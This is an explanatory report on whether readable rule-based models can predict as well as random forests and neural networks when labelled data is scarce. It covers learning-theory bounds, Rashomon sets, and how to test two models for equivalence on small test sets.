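# Can interpretable rule sets predict as well as black-box models when training data is scarce?

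## What is being compared, and what counts as scarce data?

Supervised machine learning fits a predictive model to labelled examples, which are past cases whose outcomes have been recorded. In the problems treated here, the examples form a table in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant. The last column holds the label, the outcome that the model should predict for new cases. The other columns hold features, such as age or blood pressure. Most of what follows concerns classification, where the label is a class such as "ill" or "healthy".

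A clinician can check a handful of if-then rules line by line, but not the million parameters of a neural network. Statisticians and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether making a model readable makes it less accurate. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, held that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables whose features carry meaning. The dispute matters in practice when examples are few and more are hard to get, as with a rare disease.

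### Four readable models of one small table

The designer of a structured model limits it in advance to a simple, readable form. The ten invented patients below are enough to show the main forms. The label is whether each patient had pneumonia.

| Patient | Fever | Breathless | Over 65 | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
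| 4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | yes | no | no | no |

A **rule set** is a collection of if-then rules that together make the prediction:

```
IF fever AND breathless THEN pneumonia
IF fever AND over 65 THEN pneumonia
OTHERWISE no pneumonia
```

Patient 3 has a fever, is not breathless and is over 65. Only the second rule applies to her, so the prediction is pneumonia. The order of the two rules makes no difference. Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe this common two-class form in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, where a case is positive if it satisfies at least one rule. If the rules in a set predict different classes, two of them may contradict each other on the same patient. *Interpretable Decision Sets*, by Lakkaraju,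 Bach and Leskovec, adds a default label for cases that no rule covers and a tie-breaking function for cases that several rules cover. In their experiments, one or the other was used 14% to 22% of the time.

In a **rule list** the order matters, and the first rule that applies decides:

```
IF no fever THEN no pneumonia
ELSE IF breathless THEN pneumonia
ELSE IF over 65 THEN pneumonia
ELSE no pneumonia
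```

The first two rules do not apply to patient 3, but the third does, so the prediction is again pneumonia. Each line depends on the lines above it. On its own, "if breathless then pneumonia" is right for only two of the four breathless patients, but at its place in the list it applies only to two patients with a fever, and it is right for both.

A **decision tree** sends each case through a series of branching tests until it arrives at an end point, or leaf, which holds the prediction:

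```
Over 65?
  yes: Fever?
         yes: pneumonia
         no:  no pneumonia
  no:  Fever?
         yes: Breathless?
                yes: pneumonia
                no:  no pneumonia
         no:  no pneumonia
```

Patient 3 takes the "yes" branch twice and reaches a pneumonia leaf. As Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, and anyone can rewrite a tree as a list with one rule per path. The resulting rules can mislead, though. Patient 2's path reads "not over 65, fever, breathless", which suggests that her age counted, but the tree gives the same prediction to a feverish, breathless patient of any age. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, cite earlier work showing that tree paths can contain a great many such unnecessary conditions.

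A **point score** adds up small whole numbers. Here fever adds 2 points, breathlessness 1 and age over 65 1, and a total of 3 or more means pneumonia. Patient 3 scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Such scores are common in medicine because a doctor can work them out without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reprint one that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea: 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for women. Anyone above 1 point screens positive. A woman of 62 with high blood pressure and a normal weight scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she goes to the clinic for a test.

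The four models of the invented table differ only in form. For any possible patient, they all make the same prediction, and that prediction is wrong for patient 4.

Other structured models are readable without being rules. A sparse linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, with most of the weights at zero; a point score is the special case in which the weights are small whole numbers. An additive model is more flexible, because it replaces each weight with a curve:

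g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve for one feature, and g is a fixed function that converts a probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. A reader looks up the patient's age on the age curve and her blood pressure on the blood-pressure curve, then sums the contributions. With yes/no features, each curve has only two points and the model is linear, so the extra flexibility helps only with features such as age. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), the main example below, builds its curves from many tiny trees and can add a few terms for pairs of features. A rule can combine three or four conditions, which an additive model cannot do.

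### What makes a model a black box

A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. The algorithm grows each tree on a slightly altered copy of the training table, with some randomness in which features it may use at each branch, and the forest predicts the class that gets the most votes. A person can read any single tree, but the combined vote is hard to follow. Breiman, who developed the method, called tracing a vote among 100 trees "a Herculean task" and gave forests an F for interpretability and single trees an A+. Boosting also combines many trees, but it adds them one at a time, fits each new tree to the errors that remain, and sums their outputs. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to the result at each layer. The quantities in the middle layers are learned during training and have no names, so a reader can't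 understand them even from a complete printout of the weights. Some networks now come pretrained on very many other tables.

Siala and colleagues note that forests and boosted trees are, formally, rule sets too, since every path through every tree is a rule. They differ from the two-rule set above in the number of rules and in how the rules combine. For each patient, one rule fires in each tree, and the prediction combines the outputs of all the rules that fire.

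Rudin also uses "black box" for formulas, even simple ones, that a company keeps secret. In this report, the term means only a model whose predictions nobody can follow by reading it.

Many software tools try to explain black boxes after training, usually by fitting a second, simpler model to the black box's predictions or by scoring how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box, so any explanation worth producing must be wrong somewhere. Suppose the point score above were secret and someone summarised it as "predicts pneumonia in patients with a fever". The summary would agree with the score on eight of the ten patients but misdescribe how the score treats patients 6 and 10. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more tolerant and allows that such explanations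 may convey useful information without showing how the model works. This report counts a black box with an explanation attached as a black box, not a rule set, which is compatible with both positions.

### How readable is a rule set?

Researchers cannot measure interpretability directly, so they usually count the rules, the conditions per rule and, for trees, the leaves. Lakkaraju and colleagues also measure overlap, the set of cases that satisfy two rules at once. These measures work for comparing models of the same type but work poorly across types, which is why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) does not rank different kinds of model by interpretability. The pneumonia example shows the difficulty, because the same predictions can be expressed as two rules with four conditions, a list of three one-condition rules, a tree with five leaves, or a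 score with three point values.

The evidence that smaller models are easier to understand is mixed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people priced New York apartments using a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But in most of the experiments, people who could see a model's workings were worse at correcting it when it badly misjudged an unusual apartment, apparently because the detail distracted them. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people who chose the more plausible of two rules. They found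 no preference for shorter rules, and in two of four subject areas they found a preference for longer ones. However, a long rule may seem plausible without being easy to apply. The form of a model also affects how well people understand it. In a user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people answered questions about a rule set 17% more accurately than questions about a rule list, and many described the list as though the order of its rules did not matter.

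A rule set can still be too large to interpret. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time, and he concludes that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Calling a model a tree or a rule set therefore does little to establish that a person can follow it. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) compares two decision trees, one with fewer than six rules and a conventional one more than forty times larger. Someone who wants to check a model against medical knowledge, or apply it at a bedside, gets little from a list of several hundred rules. Developers of rule learners do not always test whether people can understand the rules. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) reports the size of its rule bases but acknowledges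 that it did not measure human understanding. A claim that rules match black boxes therefore needs to state how many rules the model has.

### Three ways for data to be scarce

Scarce data here means tens to a few thousand labelled examples. The row count alone can deceive.

The number of rows per feature matters too. Fürnkranz and colleagues drew their rules from four tables. The mushroom table has 8,124 rows and 23 features, or about 350 rows per feature. The film table has 2,000 rows but 1,770 features, or barely one row per feature, and the city table has 230 rows and 679 features. Each added yes/no feature doubles the number of possible kinds of patient. Three features allow eight kinds, and the ten patients above happen to include all of them. Twenty features allow more than a million, so a table of a thousand rows is missing almost all of them.

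Data can also be scarce when one class is rare. If a hospital has records of 2,000 operations and 1% led to a certain complication, a model has only 20 examples of that complication to learn from. The other 1,980 records help show what normal operations look like, but they cannot make up for having so few examples of the complication.

### Overfitting and how to measure performance

The rule set above is wrong about patient 4, who had pneumonia but neither fever nor breathlessness. Adding the rule "if no fever and not breathless and over 65, then pneumonia" would make the model right about all ten patients. But the new rule is based on one patient, and her case may be a fluke. Fitting the accidents of a sample is called overfitting, and rule sets can do it too. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that turning every example into its own maximally specific rule reproduces any table perfectly,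 provided that no two identical rows have different labels.

For this reason researchers judge a model on cases it was not trained on. They split the table into a training set, from which the algorithm learns, and a test set, which they hold back. This is a problem when the table is small, because every row in the test set is a row lost to training. The usual remedy is cross-validation. With ten patients, one might form five pairs, train on four pairs and test on the fifth, repeat until each pair has been the test set once, and average the five results. For his smaller datasets, Breiman used a variant in which he held out a random tenth of the rows, trained on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

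Accuracy, the simplest measure of performance, is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. The four pneumonia models each classify 9 out of 10 of their training patients correctly. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. In the hospital with 20 complications in 2,000 operations, a model that always predicts "no complication" is 99% accurate but never identifies a complication.

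The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that problem by measuring ranking. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In the table, four patients with pneumonia and six without make 24 pairs. The point score ranks the patient with pneumonia higher in 20 pairs, ties in one and gets three wrong, so its AUC is 20.5/24, or about 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Rules can also rank cases if each rule assigns a risk. For example, *imodels* (Singh, Nasseri and Yu, 2022) shows a three-line list that assigns risks of 80.5%, 40% and 10%. Rudin and colleagues use an example from fertility medicine to show that padding a sample with obvious cases inflates the AUC, because almost any model ranks those cases correctly.

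### Rules from the data and rules from outside

Whether rules can predict as well as black boxes on little data is two questions. The first is whether rules that an algorithm learns from a small table predict new cases as well as a black box trained on the same rows. The second is whether rules supplied by an expert, a text or another model can stand in for the missing examples. Supplying rules is an old practice; Rudin and colleagues mention medical scores that specialists built from expertise, without any data. A supplied rule can be a hard constraint, which the model must obey, or a soft constraint, which the model is penalized for breaking.

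Patient 4 shows why the origin of a rule matters. The rule that fits her rests on a single case in the table, so an algorithm that guards against overfitting would discard it. A physician who has often seen pneumonia without fever in the elderly could supply the same rule, which would then rest on hundreds of patients outside the table. But the rule could be wrong for this hospital, whose patients may differ from the ones the physician remembers, and ten rows are too few to reveal the mistake.

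## Why might a short rule set lose little accuracy when examples are few?

A short rule set can express far fewer patterns than a random forest or a neural network. When examples are few, this restriction helps by keeping the algorithm from fitting accidents in the data, such as patient 4 in the pneumonia table. It becomes a handicap with plenty of data, because the true pattern may be one that no short rule set can express. Whether the benefit outweighs the handicap depends on the sample size, how noisy the outcomes are, and how well the black box's training method guards against fitting the same accidents.

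### Bias and variance

Imagine that an analyst draws many separate samples of 50 patients from one hospital and fits the same kind of model to each. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of those models. Variance is the scatter of the individual models around their average. For predictions of a number, such as a temperature, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, break down the expected squared error as follows:

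total error = bias² + variance + noise

No model can remove the error from noise, because identical cases sometimes have different outcomes. With yes/no labels, the sources of error are the same, but their contributions do not add up so neatly.

Brighton and Gigerenzer illustrate this with London's temperature on 50 random days of the year 2000. They fitted polynomials, curves that can bend more often as their degree rises, to those days and used them to predict the temperature on the other days. Over 5,000 such samples, raising the degree always improved the fit to the 50 days, but predictions for the other days improved at first and then got worse. A stiff curve misses real fluctuations (bias), while a very flexible one follows whichever days happen to be in the sample (variance).

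They also report a case in which the simple model was a single rule. Wübben and Wangenheim compared how well two models identified which past customers were still active. One was a rule of the form "if no purchase for nine months, then inactive", and the other was a probabilistic model fitted to 40 weeks of transactions. The rule was right about 83% of clothing customers, 77% of airline customers and 77% of music customers, compared with 75%, 74% and 77% for the fitted model. Experienced managers had recommended the cutoffs, so the rule had no variance. Part of its accuracy therefore came from the managers' knowledge rather than from its brevity.

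Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply the same reasoning to readable models in general. They treat readability as a restriction on which models an algorithm can choose. They split the chosen model's true error into approximation error, which is the lowest true error any permitted model could reach, and estimation error, which is the error added by choosing a model from limited data. A restriction cannot lower the approximation error, so it reduces the true error only if it lowers the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error.

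An invented example shows how the amount of training data can determine which model is more accurate. Suppose the best possible forest errs on 10% of patients and the best possible short rule set on 13%. With 100 training patients, the fitted forest's error rate might be 12 points above its best and the fitted rule set's 5 points above, so the forest would err on 22% of patients and the rule set on 18%. With 10,000 training patients, those gaps might shrink to 1 point and half a point, so the forest would err on 11% and the rule set on 13.5%.

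### Counting the candidates

Learning theory offers a way to put numbers on estimation error. Let H be the collection of models from which an algorithm may choose, |H| their number, and n the number of independent training examples. With probability at least 1−δ, every model in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof of this finite-class bound starts with one model, fixed before anyone sees the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of |H| models is therefore at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.

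A dataset with ten yes/no features allows 20 possible conditions, because a condition can require any one feature to be "yes" or "no". These conditions form 180 pairs on different features. Adding the empty rule, which applies to everyone, gives 201 rules with at most two conditions each, and 1 + 201 + 20,100 = 20,302 sets of at most two such rules. The table shows the margin, the square-root term, at δ = 0.05.

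| Models to choose from | Number of models | Margin, n = 100 | Margin, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule set, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| At most two rules, at most two conditions each | 20,302 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Three rules of any length | at most 3³⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁴) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Every yes/no function of the ten features | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1.89 | 0.60 |

If a set of two short rules is wrong about 10% of 100 training patients, its true error is at most about 35% with 95% confidence, a margin of about 25 percentage points. For the class of all functions, the margin at 100 patients is above 100 points, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. That class would need about 5,500 patients to reach a 25-point margin. The margin depends on the logarithm of |H|, the number of candidates, so increasing that number from twenty thousand to two hundred trillion widens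 the margin less than one might expect.

Searching even 20,302 candidate rule sets can lead to overfitting when a table has only tens of rows. Suppose the labels of 20 patients were assigned by coin flips. No rule set could then predict new patients better than chance, yet on average about four of the 20,302 would correctly label at least 18 of the 20. With 100 patients, fewer than one on average would correctly label 70 or more.

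### Why the bound does not settle the comparison

The margin is an upper limit, and it is often loose because it has to hold for every possible population of patients and for the model in H whose training error most understates its true error. It also counts rule sets that make identical predictions as different models. As Dziugaite and colleagues note, the error of the model that an algorithm returns can be much lower than this worst case. If a rule set makes no training errors, a sharper version of the bound replaces the square root with (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, and the margin at 100 patients falls from 0.25 to 0.13.

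Dziugaite and colleagues use this sharper version to warn that short rules may lose the advantage of having fewer candidates when outcomes follow a complicated but nearly exact pattern that a flexible class can capture and short rules cannot. In that case, the flexible class's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the rules' error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

The bound for all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions also describes a learner that nobody would use, because it has no preference among them. Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training, gives a flexible model a preference. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) states a version of the bound that allows for such preferences. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each model h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. When the weights are equal,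 this reduces to the finite-class bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also shows.

In the ten-feature example, such a preference widens a short rule set's margin only slightly. If the analyst gives half of the weight, in equal shares, to the 20,302 short rule sets and the other half to all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, the margin for a short rule set at 100 patients is 0.26 instead of 0.25. In exchange, the algorithm can choose a complicated function when the data clearly support one.

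Wilson tested the idea by fitting three kinds of polynomial to simulated data: degree 2, degree 15, and degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. Across three target functions and all sample sizes, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the better of the other two. The targets were smooth functions of a single variable, which suit that penalty well, and it may suit patient data less. Wilson also cites a bound that caps the error of an image classifier with millions of parameters at 16.6%, but such guarantees need many more examples than a small clinical table holds. With 100 patients, a margin of 0.25 is available only for a model that takes about 14 bits to specify, which is enough to pick one of 20,302 rule sets.

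Averaging many models also reduces variance. A single deep decision tree changes a great deal from sample to sample, but the vote of several hundred trees changes much less, so a random forest has moderate variance even though it is complicated. Brighton and Gigerenzer, who generally favour simple models, accept random forests as a counterexample to the idea that only simplicity reduces variance.

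They also found that two equally simple models can differ in variance. Take-the-best judges which of two objects ranks higher, for example which of two cities is larger. It checks one feature at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first feature on which the objects differ, so it is in effect a rule list. A "greedy" variant produces lists of the same form but recalculates each feature's reliability using only the pairs that earlier features left undecided. The variant fits its training data better, but on 83 German cities it predicted worse than take-the-best because it estimated the later features from fewer and fewer pairs. In an artificial problem with a different structure, the greedy variant predicted better. The two methods have the same H, so counting candidates cannot explain either result, and a short list has low variance only if the algorithm that builds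 it is stable.

### Simple parts take few examples to learn

The bound concerns a whole model, but Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, asked how fast an algorithm can learn one part of a rule. They studied comparisons like those of take-the-best and called each feature a cue. The most basic thing to learn about a cue is its direction, such as whether a larger garden points to the more expensive or the cheaper of two houses. Likewise, a rule for pneumonia has to count fever as evidence for or against the illness.

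Let p be the share of cases in which the cue, used in the right direction, gives the right answer, with p above one half. An informative example is a pair of houses that differ both in the cue and in price. After n independent informative examples, the learner adopts the direction that has worked more often, and flips a coin if there is a tie. The number of examples that point the right way follows a binomial distribution, so for odd n the chance of adopting the right direction is

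e₁ = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k examples out of n. For even n, half the probability of a tie comes on top. With the right direction the next prediction is correct with probability p, and with the wrong one with probability 1−p. The expected accuracy is therefore

e₂ = p·e₁ + (1−p)(1−e₁)

Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time, but a model has to learn from examples which answer the cue favors. If it goes with the majority of three independent examples, it learns the correct direction with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Its expected accuracy on a new case is then 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.614, compared with 0.7 if it already knew the direction.

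| Informative examples | Chance of the right direction | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.635 |
| no limit | 1.000 | 0.700 |

A second example doesn't improve accuracy, since it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and the same holds for every even-numbered example. Better cues are quicker to learn. A cue that is right 90% of the time gives an accuracy of 0.82 after one example and 0.88 after three. A cue that is right 55% of the time gives only 0.505 after one example, but even with unlimited examples it would reach only 0.55.

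Şimşek and Buckmann point out that a single example reaches at least 83% of the best accuracy the cue can give. That figure overstates how much the learner gains, because guessing already achieves 0.5. Measured from there, learning is still fast but is incomplete after five examples. For the 70% cue, the first example captures 40% of the possible gain, and five examples capture 67%.

Ordering the cues, which a rule list requires, is similar. Suppose one cue is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their directions are known. After one informative example, the learner puts the better cue first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, so its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72. The learner is most likely to order two cues wrongly when they are almost equally good, which is also when the wrong order reduces accuracy least.

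Combining several cues can also make up for learning each one imperfectly. Suppose an algorithm uses five examples to learn the directions of three cues, each 70% accurate when its direction is known, and then predicts by majority vote, a method called tallying. If the cues err independently, each vote is right with probability 0.635 and the majority with probability 0.70. That equals the accuracy of one such cue whose direction is known. Real cues often overlap, which reduces the gain. Şimşek and Buckmann also ran these methods on 63 real datasets, where they again learned quickly.

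The derivation does not account for finding the features that matter, which is the hardest part of learning rules from a wide table. Suppose a table has ten rows and 679 irrelevant yes/no features, each as random as a coin flip. On average, between one and two of the features will match all ten labels or contradict all ten, and an algorithm could use any of these to build a rule that looks perfect on those rows. Informative examples can also be much rarer than rows. In the hospital with 20 complications in 2,000 operations, each informative pair needs one patient with the complication, so there are at most 20 pairs that share no patient.

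### Noisy outcomes and near-ties

Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all models in a class whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that when this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

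The pneumonia table is small enough to list its Rashomon sets. Its eight kinds of patient allow 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. One of these is right about all ten patients, and six are wrong about exactly one, including the function that the four readable models express. The Rashomon set therefore has 7 members when θ = 0.1. When θ = 0.2 it has 24, and one of the added functions is a very short rule, "if over 65 then pneumonia, otherwise no pneumonia", which is wrong only about patients 2 and 5.

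Semenova and colleagues make a general argument by drawing a smaller class of models at random from a complex class of 100,000. If 1% of the complex class is near-best in true error, drawing 526 models ensures with 99% probability that the best training error in the smaller class is close to the best true error in the complex one. If only 0.1% is near-best, the draw must contain 5,156 models. They call this set-up artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random, but use it to represent cases where simple models are spread evenly among complex ones.

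A short rule set can also lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when she has an odd number of ten symptoms, and all combinations of symptoms are equally common. Two rules with two conditions each can use at most four symptoms, and whether the total is odd still depends on the other six. Every such rule set is therefore right exactly half the time. Another theorem by Semenova and colleagues does not assume that the simple models are drawn at random from the complex ones, but it requires that the loss change smoothly and that every near-best complex model have a simple model close to it. The theorem depends mostly on the second requirement, which is hard to verify for a real dataset.

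*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the large size of Rashomon sets to noise in the labels. One way noise can do this is by shrinking the differences in error between models. If a random quarter of the labels are flipped, a model with a true error of 10% will have a measured error of 30%, and a model with 14% will have 32%, so the gap between them halves. In general, randomly flipping a share ρ of the labels multiplies every gap by 1−2ρ, so more models come within any fixed margin of the best.

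In their account, noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case, so training performance becomes a poorer guide to performance on new cases. The analyst sees this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models. A larger fraction of the models in that class perform nearly as well as the best one, and some of these may be simpler still.

The evidence for these steps is mainly experimental, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. On four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower decision trees as the researchers added noise. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees of a given maximum depth rose with noise on average. Cross-validation also chose fewer trees for boosted ensembles as noise increased. A carefully tuned black box therefore adapts to noise too, and noise makes it hard for either kind of model to be much more accurate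 than the other.

The argument is weaker when the data have little noise. The datasets on which trees made few errors to begin with had smaller Rashomon sets. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, grants that the effect may not exist to the same extent when the features nearly determine the label, as the pixels of an image do when the task is to recognize a chair. Very complex networks perform best on such problems. In her own work with much noisier data, predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from decades of messy records, no complex method improved on logistic regression, a standard linear model.

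Rudin also defines simple models broadly, as anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and carefully optimised trees. She considers plain linear models and trees grown by older heuristic methods too crude for many problems, and thinks this is why Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity. Her argument supports structured models as a group, but gives no particular reason to expect that two or three rules will be accurate enough.

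### A good rule set may exist and still be hard to find

Noise and scarcity can both make models score nearly the same. Noise brings the models' true error rates closer together, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. When data is scarce, however, models can score alike even if one is much worse for new patients. In the ten-row table, "if over 65 then pneumonia" classifies one fewer patient correctly than the two-rule set, but ten rows are too few to tell which would do better on the next hundred patients.

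Suppose that some set of at most two short rules has a true error within 2 points of the best possible function of the ten features, and that the algorithm picks whichever of the 20,302 sets has the lowest training error. With 100 patients, the finite-class bound guarantees, with at least 90% probability, only that the chosen set is within about 40 points of the best function. Besides the initial 2 points, the good set's training error may exceed its true error by up to 12 points, and the chosen set's true error may exceed its training error by up to 25. With 1,000 patients, the chosen set is guaranteed to be within 14 points at the same probability. Typical results are better than these worst cases, but the existence of a good rule set does not improve these guarantees. An analyst also cannot check that a good set exists, because nobody observes true errors.

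Finding a good rule set is a separate problem. A computer can quickly try all 20,302 sets of two short rules, but the number of candidates grows rapidly with more features and longer rules. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast algorithm can always find a good set of three rules of any length, even when a perfect one exists. The problem becomes manageable if the answer can take a longer form, which uses up to 8,000 derived conditions for ten features. That form is much harder to read, and its guarantee requires more examples.

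### Simple rules as extreme priors

Psychologists have long reported that crude decision rules can beat linear regression on small samples. In one example from Parpart, Jones and Love's *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, the task was to say which of two houses had sold for more. The decision rule take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression with 20 training comparisons, but worse with 100. Parpart, Jones and Love explain such results by the prior, which is a Bayesian model's assumption about likely weights before it is fitted to any data. They dispute the conclusion, drawn by some psychologists, that ignoring information is an advantage in itself.

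Ordinary regression chooses the weights w that minimise the squared error on the training data. Ridge regression adds a penalty:

squared error + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

Here θ is the strength of the penalty, not the Rashomon margin. The penalty acts as a prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and a larger θ makes that belief stronger. Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the direction of every cue is known, so no weight can change its sign. As θ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach 1. Only the ratios affect which house comes out ahead, so in the limit the model just counts the cues in favour of each house, which is tallying, and the training data no longer influence it. When θ is close to zero, the model is close to ordinary regression. A second family of models, whose prior suppresses only the information about overlap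 between cues, has both tallying and take-the-best as limits.

Models between the extremes use all the information but discount some of it. Parpart and colleagues tested them on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show the success of simple rules, with 10, 20 and, where the data allowed, 115 training comparisons. Models with a prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every dataset and at every training size.

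The experiment gave those intermediate models some advantages. The researchers took the cue directions from the full dataset and identified the best strength by comparing performance on test cases. An analyst with ten comparisons has to choose the strength from those ten. The theoretical claim that using more information never hurts also holds only if the prior matches the problem.

Even so, the result removes one reason for preferring rules, since a model that discounts weak evidence can do at least as well as one that discards it. The better model need not be a black box, because the intermediate models in the first family are linear, with one weight per cue, and a person can read them. For flexible models, the result supports the same conclusion as Wilson's penalised curves, that a soft preference for simple patterns can give most of the protection of a hard limit. The analyst then has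 to set the strength of that preference, and cross-validation is unreliable for this with only ten or twenty examples. A fixed limit of two rules avoids that choice, but if two rules cannot express the true pattern, more data will not correct the error.

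## How can one tell from few examples that two models perform equally well?

Theory cannot settle whether a short rule set will match a black box on a particular small table, so researchers have to test both. Scarcity causes trouble here too, because a test on few cases can miss a large difference. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test cases correctly. The 95% interval for its true accuracy is about

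80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 80% ± 8 points

so a model with a true accuracy of 73% or 87% could easily have earned the same score.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose a black box and a rule set take the same 100-case test. The black box gets 84 cases right and the rule set 80. Both are right on 77 cases and both are wrong on 13, which leaves seven that only the black box gets right and three that only the rule set gets right. Only those ten cases separate the models. If the two were equally good, each of the ten would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as seven to three would happen 34% of the time (the p-value). By convention, researchers call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 5%, so here they would report no significant difference.

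The 95% interval for the black box's advantage runs from −2 to +10 percentage points. The result is compatible with equal accuracy, but also with the black box correctly classifying ten more patients in every hundred. Almost any two models will show "no significant difference" if the test set is small enough.

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, compared five classification methods in pairs on 54 datasets, making 540 comparisons. The standard test showed no significant difference in 341 of them, but in only 74 of those was there a 95% probability that the accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. Forty of the 74 came from a single pair, a decision-tree method and a modified version of it. The other nine pairs accounted for the remaining 34, out of 291 comparisons with no significant difference.

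### The equivalence margin

To show that two models perform equally well, a researcher first picks an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) calls it a limit of practical irrelevance. The models count as equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lies inside the margin. With a margin of ±2 points, the interval from −2 to +10 fails because it extends past +2. If the only concern is that the rule set might be worse, the interval only has to exclude deficits larger than the margin.

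Benavoli and colleagues use a margin of ±1 point of accuracy, but *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) points out that no margin is uniquely correct. The choice depends on how serious an error would be. Researchers also have to choose the margin before they see the results, since someone who has already seen a gap of 3 points can always decide that 5 points would be tolerable.

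The number of test cases needed depends on how often the models disagree. Let d be the share of cases that exactly one of them gets right. When their accuracies are close, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 1.96 × √(d/n) to either side, where n is the number of test cases. To bring it within ±m, one needs

n = d × (1.96 / m)²

If d is 10% and m is 2 points, n is 0.10 × 98², or about 960.

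| Cases only one model gets right | Within ±5 points | Within ±2 points | Within ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 480 | 1,921 |
| 10% | 154 | 960 | 3,842 |
| 20% | 307 | 1,921 | 7,683 |

These numbers are minimums. With 960 cases, the interval fits inside a ±2 margin only if the models tie exactly. An 80% chance of showing that two equal models are equivalent requires about 2,600 cases. The formula also assumes that both models are tested on the same cases, so that an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. If each model had its own test set and an accuracy of 80%, each would need about 3,070 cases instead of 960. Good benchmarks therefore test all models on the same cases. In *TabReliBench* (2026), every model gets the same rows and the same split in each repetition.

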